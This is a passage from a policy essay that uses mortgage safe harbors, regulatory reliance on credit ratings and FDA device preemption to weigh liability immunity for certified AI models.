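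The American Bankers Association had repeatedly warned that markets were becoming too dependent on a temporary measure, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2019). The patch was only one cause of that dependence. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac already dominated the market in 2013, and lenders like selling loans to them because it quickly turns the loans into cash. Rising house prices also pushed more borrowers' debt-to-income ratios above 43%.

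Loans that lenders ran through the software but did not sell to either company are better evidence of the patch's effect, since ease of sale can't explain why lenders used the software for them. The CFPB found no jump in submissions relative to purchases when the rule took effect. It did find that lenders used the software somewhat more in later years, especially for loans with debt-to-income ratios above 43% and for self-employed borrowers, whose income is hard to document under Appendix Q. Lenders therefore seem to have used the software partly for its legal protection, but the effect was modest and the bureau could not separate it from other market trends.

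Lenders also copied the software's rules where there was no legal reward for it. Fannie Mae's software rejected most loans with debt-to-income ratios above 45%. Even before 2014, the number of loans also dropped sharply at 45% among mortgages too large for Fannie Mae to buy. Many banks ran those loans through the software anyway or applied its rules by hand. A safe harbor can strengthen this imitation, but removing the safe harbor would not end it.

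The CFPB scheduled the patch to expire by January 2021, then extended it until a new definition of a qualified mortgage became mandatory. The CFPB's *Qualified Mortgage Definition Under the Truth in Lending Act (Regulation Z)* (2020) set that definition, replacing the 43% limit with a test based on the loan's price. In June 2026 the bureau was preparing to ask the public about mortgage regulation, including possible changes to the ability-to-repay rule (Nunes, 2026, *CFPB to explore mortgage rule changes as RFI heads to OMB*).

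### Lending around the 43% limit

The patch did not cover jumbo loans, which are too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. A jumbo loan above the 43% debt-to-income limit therefore lost its legal protection in January 2014, while a smaller loan to a borrower with the same ratio could keep it. DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon (2019), in *Regulating Household Leverage*, used this difference to measure how lenders responded to legal risk.

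They compared interest rates on jumbo loans above and below the 43% limit, before and after the rule took effect. Rates on unprotected loans rose by 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points relative to protected ones, with a jump right at the limit. Adding smaller loans as a comparison group gave nearly the same result.

To measure the rule's effect on the amount of lending, they estimated how many jumbo loans lenders would have made at each debt-to-income ratio in 2014 without it. They started from the 2013 pattern and adjusted it for changes among smaller loans. They then subtracted the extra loans just below 43% from the loans missing above it to find how much lending disappeared.

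Of every 100 jumbo loans that would have been above the limit, about 35 were missing from that range. About 20 had moved below the limit, for example because the borrower took a smaller loan, and 15 were never made. Under other assumptions about how far below the limit borrowers moved, the number never made ranged from 9 to 18. The main estimate implies that the rule eliminated about $600 million of lending in 2014.

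The higher interest rate can't explain a drop of this size. DeFusco and colleagues used earlier research to calculate that the higher rate should have led borrowers to shrink their loans by less than 0.5%. A typical borrower above the limit would have had to shrink the loan by about 4.4% to get below it. Most of the drop therefore probably came from lenders unwilling to make unprotected loans.

The CFPB had estimated lenders' expected losses from lawsuits at only 0.12% to 0.40% of the loan amount, or about $770 to $2,560 on the average jumbo loan in the study. When DeFusco and colleagues wrote, nobody had sued under the rule. Lenders may have worried about a rare large loss or about how judges would apply a new standard. The drop was larger among lenders that relied on brokers or other outside firms to collect borrowers' documents, perhaps because these lenders were less sure that the documents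 would hold up in court.

The CFPB found an even larger response in data from nine large lenders. Among home buyers above the limit who could not use the patch, the rule displaced 63% to 70% of the applications that these lenders would otherwise have approved between 2014 and 2016. The average income and credit score of rejected applicants rose, which suggests that lenders were avoiding legal risk and not just rejecting borrowers who would default. But they may also have been responding to a separate rule that required holders of unprotected loans to keep more capital.

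These lenders reacted more strongly than one would expect from the worked example's simple cost comparison. If deployers of AI models behave similarly, even a small legal risk could push many of them toward a certified model. That would help a government that wants to encourage certification, but it would also concentrate the market more than one would predict from the expected liability.

The study provides much less evidence about vigilance, because DeFusco and colleagues measured how many loans lenders made and at what price, not how carefully lenders examined each borrower. The protection also depended on a feature of the loan, so the results don't show whether lenders would accept a worse model in exchange for immunity.

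The CFPB measured the share of loans above the 43% limit on which the borrower fell at least 60 days behind within two years. For loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought, that share rose from 0.6% of those made in 2012 and 2013 to 1.0% of those made in 2014 and 2015. For loans outside the safe harbor, it stayed at 0.6%. Moral hazard would produce this pattern, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had also loosened their standards, and lenders had become choosier about unprotected loans.

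The 43% limit was also a crude measure of risk, though lenders gave up a lot of business to meet it. DeFusco and colleagues found little evidence that jumbo loans just above the limit had defaulted more often than those just below it during the housing crisis. Among all mortgages, higher ratios did go with more defaults. But the researchers estimated that applying the limit to the whole market would have reduced the five-year default rate on loans made in 2007 by only about 0.2 percentage points, when as many as 24% of those loans defaulted.

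### Fannie Mae's relief for validated data

Fannie Mae also protects lenders by contract. A lender that sells it a loan makes promises about the loan and the borrower, and if any promise is false, Fannie Mae can require the lender to buy the loan back. Fannie Mae began to relax this rule for lenders that validated a borrower's income, assets and employment through Desktop Underwriter (Fannie Mae 2016). Lenders could already use outside companies' verification reports, but according to Fannie Mae's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they had remained responsible for errors in those reports.

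Fannie Mae's *Limited Waiver and Enforcement Relief of Representations and Warranties* (2025) sets out the current terms. If the software validates a borrower's income, Fannie Mae won't hold the lender responsible for an error in the income calculation or in the data on the verification report. Similar relief applies to employment and assets.

The terms of the relief affect how much lenders gain from checking a tool's result. A lender that uses an approved outside tool to calculate a self-employed borrower's income must enter exactly the amount the tool produces. A loan officer who thinks the amount is too high can't enter a lower one without giving up the relief. HUD's industry-standard defense might have penalized corrections in the same way. Under Fannie Mae's better rule for its own Income Calculator, the lender may use a lower figure than the tool produces but not a higher one.

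Lenders must also investigate any information that conflicts with what they entered. If a validated report shows a salary of $90,000 but a pay stub in the file suggests $60,000, the lender loses the relief if it ignores the pay stub. Lenders therefore still have a reason to read the file, but this requirement doesn't give them a reason to look for problems beyond it.

The relief differs from a legal safe harbor because the company that grants it bears much of the loss. If bad data lead to defaults, Fannie Mae pays, so it has a reason to vet the companies that supply the reports. Lenders that receive the waiver for software-approved loans are still bound by their promises about the ability-to-repay rule, and a contract between a lender and Fannie Mae does not take away a borrower's right to sue.

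The effect on loan quality is hard to predict. Lenders may check less, but data that come directly from an employer or a bank are harder to fake than documents the borrower supplies. A fair test would compare defaults by similar borrowers with and without validated data.

### The case for a common standard

Standardization can make credit cheaper. Investors who buy mortgages from hundreds of lenders can't study each lender's methods, but they can learn one set of rules and rely on a guarantee. Private mortgage securities give investors no such guarantee. In that market, the CFPB found that borrowers with loans outside the qualified category paid about 1.19 percentage points more than similar borrowers with safe-harbor loans. Risks missing from the data may explain part of that gap, which is much larger than the 0.10 to 0.15 points that DeFusco and colleagues attributed to the rule.

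The patch also kept credit available to borrowers above the 43% limit, as the CFPB had intended. When lenders use the same software, two people with the same finances should get the same answer from different lenders, and a loan officer's prejudice should have less influence.

But when lenders use the same software, they can all make the same mistake. One case involved short sales, in which a lender agrees to let a homeowner sell for less than the mortgage debt. JD Supra's *Take a Load Off Fannie* explains that Fannie Mae would not buy a loan made within seven years of a foreclosure or within two years of a short sale. A credit bureau used different codes for the two events, but Desktop Underwriter treated them the same, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Rules CRA Cannot Be Held Liable Under FCRA* (2018). Lender after lender could therefore reject a borrower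 who had gone through a short sale for five years longer than Fannie Mae's rules required.

Supporters of standardization can fairly reply that one correction would fix this for every lender, an argument HUD made in favor of suing developers. If each lender had its own system, borrowers might have to find and challenge the same error many times.

But borrowers had trouble holding anyone responsible. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the credit bureau, which had reported the two events differently. In 2019 it overturned a judgment against Fannie Mae, holding over one dissent that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. These rulings covered only that law, but they left borrowers less able to force a correction at the one place where it would have helped everybody.

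### The required credit score

For decades, lenders that wanted to sell loans to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac generally had to use Classic FICO, a credit score from Fair Isaac. This requirement was a condition of sale, not a safe harbor, but while the patch was in force, it also helped determine which loans could get legal protection. A rival score might predict default better, but lenders had little reason to pay for one if they still had to buy the FICO score.

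Bill Pulte, who heads the agency that regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, says FICO has raised the price of a score by 1,800% since 2020. Pulte is campaigning against the company, but investors also seem to have valued its market position highly. FICO's shares fell about 20% on September 4, 2026, when Pulte opened the market to a competitor, VantageScore 4.0, according to *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately* (Once, 2026). Pulte also said that day that lenders might soon need credit reports from only two bureaus instead of three, and this may have contributed to the fall.

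The requirement also affected who could borrow. Once reports that VantageScore 4.0 can score about 33 million more American adults than Classic FICO, partly because it uses rent and utility payments. When almost every lender depends on the same score, someone it can't score has few other places to borrow. The requirement also protected Classic FICO from newer models by the same company. *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore* (Sinnock, 2026) reports that FICO's successor model, 10T, was still awaiting adoption by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in late September.

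Lenders have adopted VantageScore 4.0 quickly since the market opened. A pilot limited to 50 lenders began in May 2026, and by the end of August the score had been used for more than 9% of the mortgages that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac packaged into securities. Two large lenders, United Wholesale Mortgage and Rocket, drove the early growth (Finkelstein, 2026, *UWM, Rocket drive early VantageScore 4.0 adoption, others lag*). In September, after the pilot ended, 37% of conventional applications created in Desktop Underwriter included the new score (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*). Some of those applications may also have included a FICO score.

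The market is still concentrated. The three national credit bureaus together created VantageScore and supply the data behind both scores, so an error in a bureau's records can affect a borrower whichever score the lender uses.

Competition between credit-scoring companies could also reward lenient scores. Lenders used to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before pricing a loan, but since October 1 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have priced VantageScore and FICO scores on the same scale. Bolivar cites a lender's account of borrowers with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. A lender that sees both has a reason to use the higher one, because it can get the borrower a cheaper loan, even though the borrower is no less likely to default. If enough lenders do this, the scoring companies will have a reason to make their scores generous.

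## Credit ratings written into financial regulation

Bond issuers can also look for the agency that will give them the most generous rating. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, on a scale that runs from AAA down to "junk". Starting in 1975, US regulators wrote the ratings of a few recognized agencies into rules for brokers, banks, funds and insurers. This came close to a safe harbor for approved models, and it lasted long enough for economists to study its effects.

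### Ratings as a legal test

In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) changed its rule on how much capital brokers must keep. Capital is, roughly, the money that a firm's owners lose before its creditors lose anything. The new rule let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds, but only if the rating came from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". The SEC wanted to exclude agencies that would give any bond a high rating for a fee. It recognized Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, and other regulators adopted its list. Money market funds later had to hold mostly short-term debt with top ratings, and state regulators let insurers hold less capital against highly rated bonds.

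A firm could meet such a rule on the day it bought a bond, without looking at the loans behind it. Even if its own analysts thought a AAA bond was dangerous, it could count the bond as safe. HUD's industry-standard defense would have worked similarly, because a lender would have had to show where its model came from but not that the model was accurate.

The comparison with a legal safe harbor isn't exact, because banks that held highly rated bonds got a lower capital requirement rather than protection from lawsuits, and they still lost their own money if the bonds went bad. That should have kept them more careful than a deployer with immunity, whose mistakes harm other people. But the owners of a bank with little capital can lose only a little, and the rest of the loss falls on creditors or taxpayers.

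### What a AAA rating saved a bank

US banks had to hold capital equal to at least 8% of their assets, with each asset multiplied by a risk weight. Ordinary home mortgages had a weight of 50%. In 2002 the Recourse Rule tied the weights of privately issued mortgage securities to their credit ratings.

| $100 million of | Risk weight | Minimum capital |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary home mortgages | 50% | $4 million |
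| Mortgage securities rated AAA or AA | 20% | $1.6 million |
| Mortgage securities rated A | 50% | $4 million |
| Mortgage securities rated BBB | 100% | $8 million |
| Mortgage securities rated BB | 200% | $16 million |

A bank that sold $100 million of mortgages and bought AAA securities backed by similar mortgages therefore needed $2.4 million less capital. It could use that capital to support more loans or securities. The reduction was smaller for some banks, because a separate rule limited their total borrowing whatever kind of assets they held.

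Some of this saving made sense. A mortgage security divides a pool of loans into slices called tranches, and the lowest tranche absorbs losses first. If the lower tranches make up 10% of the pool, the top tranche loses nothing until losses pass 10%. The top tranche is therefore safer than the loans if the lower tranches are large enough. The rating agencies decided how large they had to be, and typically rated 80% to 95% of a pool of subprime or similarly risky mortgages AAA.

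In *The Recourse Rule*, a brief from the free-market Mercatus Center, Miller (2018) found that some bank holding companies bought more of the favored securities after the change and suffered for it in the crisis. Many large banks did not respond this way, though they all had the same incentive.

### Three agencies

The SEC recognized only four more agencies in the 25 years after 1975, and mergers had absorbed all four by the end of 2000. In 2006, Congress made recognition easier to obtain. White, in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies*, attributes much of the agencies' central role in the bond market to their place in regulation.

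The original three still held 98.8% of outstanding ratings in 2007, according to a staff report by the SEC (2025). At the end of 2023 they held 94.15%, with S&P at 50%, Moody's at 32% and Fitch at 12%, and they earned 91.9% of the industry's revenue. Regulation can't account for all of this, because investors also like to compare bonds on a familiar scale and a new agency has no track record. But the slow decline since 2007 suggests that opening the list to competitors does not undo the advantage of having been on it for decades.

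These totals also overstate concentration in some markets. Government bonds account for about three-quarters of all ratings, and without them the three agencies' share drops to about 79%. For asset-backed securities, the category that includes mortgage securities, their share is 67%. In 2023 a newer agency, Kroll, rated every new US deal that pooled commercial mortgages from many borrowers, while Moody's and S&P each rated about half.

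### How a legal advantage can weaken the certifier

*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) shows how regulation can undermine the usual reason for trusting a paid rating agency, which is that it has a reputation to protect. Issuers pay for a rating because investors believe it, so an agency that rates carelessly eventually loses its customers. But once a high rating also reduces a buyer's capital requirement, it is valuable even if nobody believes it.

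An invented example, much simpler than their model, shows the logic. An agency can investigate 100 issuers for $1 million and find that 60 are sound. Investors trust its ratings, so a AAA rating saves each sound issuer $50,000 in interest. The rating also has regulatory value, because banks accept a lower return on a bond that requires them to hold less capital. The agency charges issuers the full amount they save.

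If the regulatory value is $20,000 per issuer, the agency earns $3.2 million by investigating and rating only the sound issuers AAA. If it skipped the investigation and rated all 100 AAA, investors would learn to ignore the ratings, and the agency would earn only the regulatory value, $2 million in total. If the regulatory value rises to $80,000, the agency earns $6.8 million by investigating and $8 million by rating everyone AAA. It stops investigating once the regulatory value passes $50,000. If the securities are more complex and the investigation costs $2 million, that threshold falls to $25,000.

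The buyers in this example know that the ratings are worthless as information and pay for them anyway. Opp and colleagues reach the same result when the regulatory advantage is large enough. A smaller advantage can make ratings more or less informative, depending partly on the mix of good and bad issuers, but in their model it always increases the volume of highly rated securities.

The argument carries over to AI if a certificate removes liability. A deployer would pay for a certified model to get the immunity, whatever it thought of the certifier. The more liability the certificate removed, the less the certifier would have to lose by lowering its standards. This complicates the case for using immunity to attract developers to certification, because greater immunity may attract more of them to a less informative certificate.

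### Evidence from commercial mortgages

The 2002 rule change also let economists test whether investors valued the regulatory advantage. It cut the capital a bank needed against $100 million of AAA securities backed by commercial mortgages from $8 million to $1.6 million. Stanton and Wallace (2018), in *CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and Regulatory-Capital Arbitrage*, compared the yields on commercial mortgage securities with those on corporate bonds. After the change, the gap shrank significantly for AA and AAA securities. It did not shrink comparably for lower-rated securities, which had no similar change in capital treatment.

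Investors therefore seem to have paid for the lower capital requirement. This doesn't show that they had become careless, since even a bank that checked every loan would have paid more for a security that required it to hold less capital.

In *CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and the Crisis of 2007-2009*, an earlier version of the research, Stanton and Wallace (2010) found that commercial lenders had not changed how they priced a given loan, and that defaults stayed in line with those of the 1970s and 1980s. But the rating agencies had allowed the cushion beneath the top tranches to become too thin. For example, if a pool loses 15% of its value, a AAA tranche with a 30% cushion loses nothing, but one with a 12% cushion takes losses even though the loans are no worse. Stanton and Wallace blame the thinner cushions for most of the collapse in the commercial mortgage securities market.

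That is good evidence that standards fell, which fits Opp and colleagues' prediction. It is weaker evidence that the capital rule caused the decline, because the agencies had other reasons to be generous, including that they were paid by the issuers whose securities they rated.

### A certifier paid by those it certifies

Until around 1970, the rating agencies earned their money by selling ratings to investors. They then began charging issuers instead, partly because photocopiers made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. This created a conflict of interest, but it caused no disaster in corporate bonds comparable to the one in mortgage securities. Thousands of companies issue corporate bonds, so no single customer matters very much to an agency, but a small number of investment banks arranged most mortgage securities, and each could take a lot of business to a rival agency.

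Senator Carl Levin, who led an investigation of Moody's and S&P, concluded that the agencies had let Wall Street influence their analysis and that "they did it for the money", according to a 2010 statement released by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The three largest agencies' annual revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly from complex securities. Banker & Tradesman's *Panel credit raters triggered financial crisis* reports that the investigators also released internal documents showing that both agencies had failed to heed their own staff's warnings about the mortgage market.

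An issuer could also show a deal to several agencies and hire the most lenient. In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) looked for signs of this in securities built from other asset-backed securities. Tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, and their downgrades tended to be more severe. This would happen if issuers had picked the one agency willing to give a high rating. The researchers call the evidence suggestive, since deals with a single rating may have been riskier in other ways.

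Adding more agencies doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse by giving issuers more places to shop for favorable ratings. Any AI law that lets developers choose among competing certifiers carries the same risk. Charging investors instead of issuers wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because a bank that wants a high return and a low capital requirement may also prefer a generous rating.

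Regulators now try to limit the conflict directly. An SEC rule bars an agency from rating a client that provides 10% or more of the agency's annual revenue, and in March 2026 the SEC refused to give the agency Egan-Jones a temporary exemption, according to Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026). Regulators must constantly work to enforce such rules. The SEC staff's 2025 report describes one agency where a senior employee involved in sales also helped decide ratings, and another that had rewarded analysts for speed without regard to quality.

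### One mistake about house prices

The agencies' models of mortgage securities all assumed that house prices would not fall sharply across the whole country at once. Prices had fallen in single regions, so the models treated a pool of loans from many states as well diversified. Moody's model put little weight on a sharp national decline, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the federal panel that investigated the crisis.

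The assumption mattered even more for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which bundled the riskier tranches of many mortgage securities and divided the bundle into new tranches. Suppose a CDO holds ten mortgage securities, each with a 5% chance of default, and its top tranche loses money only if at least four of them default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 1,000. If all ten depend on national house prices and default together, it is 1 in 20. Each security is equally risky in both cases, so an analyst could judge every one correctly and still be wrong about the top tranche's risk by a factor of 50.

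House prices then fell nationally. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities AAA between 2000 and 2007, and eventually downgraded 83% of those it rated AAA in 2006. Benmelech and Dlugosz report that Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches across all types of structured securities in 2007 and 2008, and that nearly a third of these had been rated AAA. By mid-2008, AAA securities backed by subprime mortgages from 2007 were trading at about half their face value.

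A second rating offered little protection, because another agency had probably made the same assumption. Regulation also tied banks' capital requirements to ratings, so when an agency cut a security from AAA to BB, the requirement on $100 million of it rose from $1.6 million to $16 million for every bank that held it. Those banks then had a reason to sell at the same time, when few other firms wanted to buy.

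Many buyers had not been monitoring the securities they held. Citigroup's chief executive told the commission that holding $40 billion of highly rated mortgage securities would not have caught his attention. The co-head of its investment bank reported spending a small fraction of 1% of his time on them. Citigroup had no legal immunity and stood to lose its own money, yet the ratings seem to have replaced scrutiny. It is hard to say how much of that came from the capital rules and how much from ordinary trust in the agencies.

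### Other causes of the crisis

The commission's majority blamed the crisis mainly on causes other than ratings. It said the collapse of a housing bubble set off the crisis, and blamed cheap credit, weak supervision, reckless lending and poor management for the bubble and the damage that followed. The five largest investment banks had so little capital that, by one measure, a fall of less than 3% in the value of its assets could wipe one out, and they depended on loans they had to renew every night. A firm in that position could fail even if the ratings were only slightly wrong. Foreign investors also wanted safe dollar assets, which gave them a reason to buy AAA securities whatever American capital rules required.

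KUNC's *Human action and inaction caused 2008 financial crisis report concludes* (2011) reports that six Democrats on the commission signed its conclusions and its four Republicans dissented, with one dissent calling the majority's explanation too broad. Ireland and Spain also had housing bubbles, which is a problem for any account that relies mainly on one American rule.

The losses on the securities were also smaller than the downgrades suggest. Ospina and Uhlig estimated that mortgage securities issued without a government-backed guarantee lost less than $350 billion through 2013, or about 6.5% of their pre-crisis value, according to NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis*. AAA securities lost 2.3% on average, and those backed by subprime loans did particularly well. On this evidence, panic and forced sales caused much of the damage, and many of the original ratings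 were less absurd than they looked in 2008.

But investors expected AAA securities to be almost free of risk, so an average loss of 2.3% still means the ratings were seriously wrong. Government rescues and low interest rates after the crisis probably reduced the losses. The study also leaves out CDOs, where the error about correlation did the most harm.

There is also evidence that some sellers believed the ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that some of the firms that arranged CDOs kept the top tranches for themselves because they believed their own models. Better incentives for certifiers would not have been enough to correct a mistake that buyers, sellers and certifiers all sincerely made.

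### Taking ratings out of the rules

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules and substitute other standards of creditworthiness. Bank regulators replaced the ratings-based risk weights for mortgage securities in 2013. One main substitute was a formula based on the capital requirement for the underlying loans, the amount of loss other investors absorb first, and the share of loans that are seriously delinquent or in default.

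For a healthy pool of ordinary mortgages with a 10% cushion, the formula gives a risk weight below the 20% minimum, so the minimum applies. A bank therefore needs $1.6 million of capital against $100 million of the top tranche, as it did with a AAA rating. If 10% of the loans fall at least 90 days behind, the requirement rises to about $3.5 million, whether or not any agency has downgraded the security. The formula removes the conflict of interest, since no issuer pays for the result, but the banks that use it still share one model. Two pools with the same inputs get the same requirement even if one contains much riskier borrowers.

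Dodd-Frank also made the agencies easier to sue. It repealed a rule that had protected them from liability as experts when an issuer included their ratings in the official documents for a bond sale. The agencies then refused to let issuers include the ratings. SEC rules required ratings in the documents for many asset-backed securities, so sales stalled. Within days the SEC agreed not to enforce the requirement, and it later extended that relief indefinitely. Supporters of safe harbors could fairly cite this as a case of certifiers refusing to accept liability for their work. The episode also shows how much bargaining power certifiers have once a market can't operate without them.

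Fraud suits were still possible. The Justice Department sued S&P in 2013 over its mortgage ratings from 2004 to 2007, and in 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle with the department and a group of states.

Dodd-Frank did not bind state insurance regulators, but after the crisis they replaced ratings for mortgage securities with loss estimates from outside firms they hired. That fixed the problem of who pays the certifier. *Regulatory reform and risk-taking*, a study by the economists Becker and Opp, found that the change also left insurers with much lower capital requirements than the old system would have imposed. A regulator that chooses its own model can still face industry pressure to choose a lenient one.

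For most other bonds, insurers' capital requirements still depend on ratings. The current dispute is over private credit, meaning loans that investment firms make directly to companies. The Financial Times reported that the insurance commissioners' association published and later withdrew a study that found small agencies rated insurers' private credit more generously than large ones did, and that Kroll accused Fitch of misleading the market by citing the study. Kroll and Fitch compete to rate private credit.

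Investors also rely on ratings in their own contracts and policies, which Dodd-Frank did not affect. CalPERS, the largest US public pension fund, accepts ratings only from S&P, Moody's and Fitch in several of its investment programs, according to an opinion article in Open Banker. At the end of 2025, fifteen years after Congress told regulators to stop relying on ratings, the three agencies still accounted for 92.9% of outstanding ratings in the United States.

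## Medical devices: regulatory approval as a shield for the maker

A triple-A rating only lowered the capital a bank needed, whereas federal approval of a medical device blocks most lawsuits by patients the device injures. The Supreme Court has limited this protection to devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews in depth, which include very few AI devices.

### Approval and clearance

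Before 1976, federal law required FDA approval for new drugs but left new medical devices largely to the states. About 2.2 million American women used the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, in the early 1970s, and a House report linked it to 16 deaths. After the device failed, Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which divide devices into three classes by risk. Elastic bandages are in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II, and pacemakers and replacement heart valves in Class III.

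A new Class III device normally needs premarket approval. The maker submits clinical evidence, the design, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label, and the FDA approves the device only if it finds a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The Supreme Court's 2008 opinion in *Riegel v. Medtronic* puts the average review at 1,200 hours. The FDA weighs harm against benefit, so an approved device can still be risky. It allowed the sale of a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of the children who used it survived.

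The other main route is called 510(k), after a section of the law. The maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and the FDA clears it without formally deciding whether it is safe and effective. Congress created this route because it had let devices from before 1976 stay on sale and wanted to limit their advantage over newer rivals. Most new devices now reach the market this way. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices and approved 32.

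Clearance also costs much less than approval. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies, whose FDA-related costs averaged $24 million for a device that went through 510(k) and $75 million for one that needed premarket approval.

### Lohr and Riegel

The 1976 law prohibits states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A state therefore can't run its own approval system without the FDA's permission. It was less clear whether the ban also covered lawsuits, in which a jury may decide that the maker should have designed its device differently.

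Lora Lohr and her husband sued Medtronic in Florida over a pacemaker, alleging negligence and strict liability. The pacemaker was a Class III device but had reached the market through 510(k), according to the Supreme Court's summary of the case. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed the claims to proceed. It reasoned that the FDA had not required the pacemaker to have any particular design. The agency had only exempted it from a full review because it was equivalent to an older device, so a jury that found the design negligent would not contradict the FDA.

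*Riegel* concerned an approved device, a Medtronic balloon catheter that a doctor used in 1996 to open Charles Riegel's diseased coronary artery. The label advised against using the catheter in arteries like Riegel's or inflating it beyond 8 atmospheres. The doctor inflated it to 10, and it burst on the fifth attempt. Riegel needed life support and emergency surgery but survived. He and his wife sued Medtronic over the catheter's design, label and manufacture.

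The Court ruled for Medtronic by eight votes to one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.*, the decision bars claims of strict liability, breach of implied warranty, and negligence in designing, testing, labeling, or selling an approved device, insofar as those claims would impose requirements different from the FDA's.

Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that approval, unlike clearance, imposes federal requirements on a particular device, because the maker must build it almost exactly as its application describes. He then argued that a state's negligence and strict liability rules are requirements too, because damages are meant to change what companies do. He thought juries deserved less deference than state regulators, who could at least weigh a device's benefits against its risks, because a jury sees the patient the device injured but not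 the patients it helped.

This argument applies well to AI. A developer can make a model that looks for strokes on brain scans more sensitive so that it catches more of them, but more healthy people will then undergo further tests. A jury considering one missed stroke sees the harm to that patient but not the healthy people who were spared those tests.

Patients can still sue if the maker violated the FDA's own requirements. The maker must also report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, and the FDA can withdraw its approval. The shield is therefore closer to conditional than to full immunity. But a violation can be hard to prove, even when the device is faulty. Baird (2024), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend device makers, cites a court's observation that many courts do not presume from a recall that the maker broke FDA rules.

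Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that Congress had meant to displace state approval systems, such as the one California set up in 1970, not lawsuits. The 1976 law was supposed to protect consumers, and it gave injured patients no federal compensation to replace what they would lose if they couldn't sue. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with her about the law's purpose and found no evidence that Congress thought lawsuits were holding back new devices, but he voted with the majority because he thought the law's wording covered lawsuits too.

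Ginsburg's best argument was that courts had overwhelmingly allowed patients to sue the makers of approved drugs, even though the FDA reviews new drugs at least as rigorously as Class III devices. A company could still show the jury its FDA approval as evidence of care. Scalia replied that Congress had written a preemption clause for devices and none for drugs. That may settle what the law means, but it doesn't explain why device makers need a shield that drug makers had done without for decades.

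Under the two decisions, a device maker's protection depends on how thoroughly the FDA reviewed the device. HUD's industry-standard defense would have required no review of the model, and the rating agencies decided for themselves how carefully to look. A device maker can't shop among competing agencies, and it is protected only after the FDA has examined the product itself. This fits Schwartzstein and Shleifer's condition that the regulator be good at telling safe firms from unsafe ones, at least at the time of approval.

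### How many AI devices have the shield

FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* sorted the FDA's list of AI devices by route when it had 1,247 entries.

| Route | AI devices | What the maker must show | Protection from injury suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 1,195 (96%) | Equivalence to an existing device | Little, under *Lohr* |
| De Novo | 36 (3%) | That a novel device is safe enough for a lower class | Not decided in *Lohr* or *Riegel* |
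| Premarket approval | 16 (1%) | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Most claims barred, under *Riegel* |

The proportions have barely changed since. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and Youn, 2026) counted 1,430 authorizations by the end of 2025, of which 1,376 were 510(k) clearances. Some of these are new versions of the same product. The list had grown to 1,614 entries by September 4, 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). If 1.3% of those have premarket approval, as in the earlier count, *Riegel* protects about 20 devices. Even if courts gave De Novo devices the same protection, the protected share would be only about 4%.

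No device on the list uses generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA has therefore dealt mostly with narrower AI systems than the frontier models that recent bills address.

Developers have been willing to sell medical AI without immunity, since the FDA authorized 331 AI devices in 2025 alone. This weakens the claim that they need immunity to enter a market, though more might have entered with it. We can infer less from these authorizations about whether developers would seek a voluntary certificate without a legal reward, because they can't legally sell most of these devices without going through the FDA.

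Authorizations are also spread across many companies. Of the 740 companies with an AI device on the list, 502 have only one, and the 13 most active account for 17% of devices, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. Authorization counts don't show how many hospitals use each device, so use could be much more concentrated.

Requiring a deeper review would probably reduce the number of companies that enter a market. Rogers studied device types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II, which usually replaced premarket approval with clearance. The number of new companies entering these markets rose by about 600% relative to similar device types. Device applications rose by roughly 850% among the companies with the least FDA experience but only about 50% among those with the most. A legislature that grants immunity only after a review as thorough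 as premarket approval may therefore get better-tested models from fewer developers, even if the immunity attracts nobody.

### What changed after *Riegel*

After the 2008 decision, litigation over approved devices fell significantly compared with litigation over cleared devices that had many reported problems. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found this by following 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 and matching their FDA applications with 215,483 injury cases, which federal courts had grouped into 37 large proceedings. Comparing approved devices with cleared ones helps rule out causes that affected both, such as more advertising by plaintiffs' lawyers.

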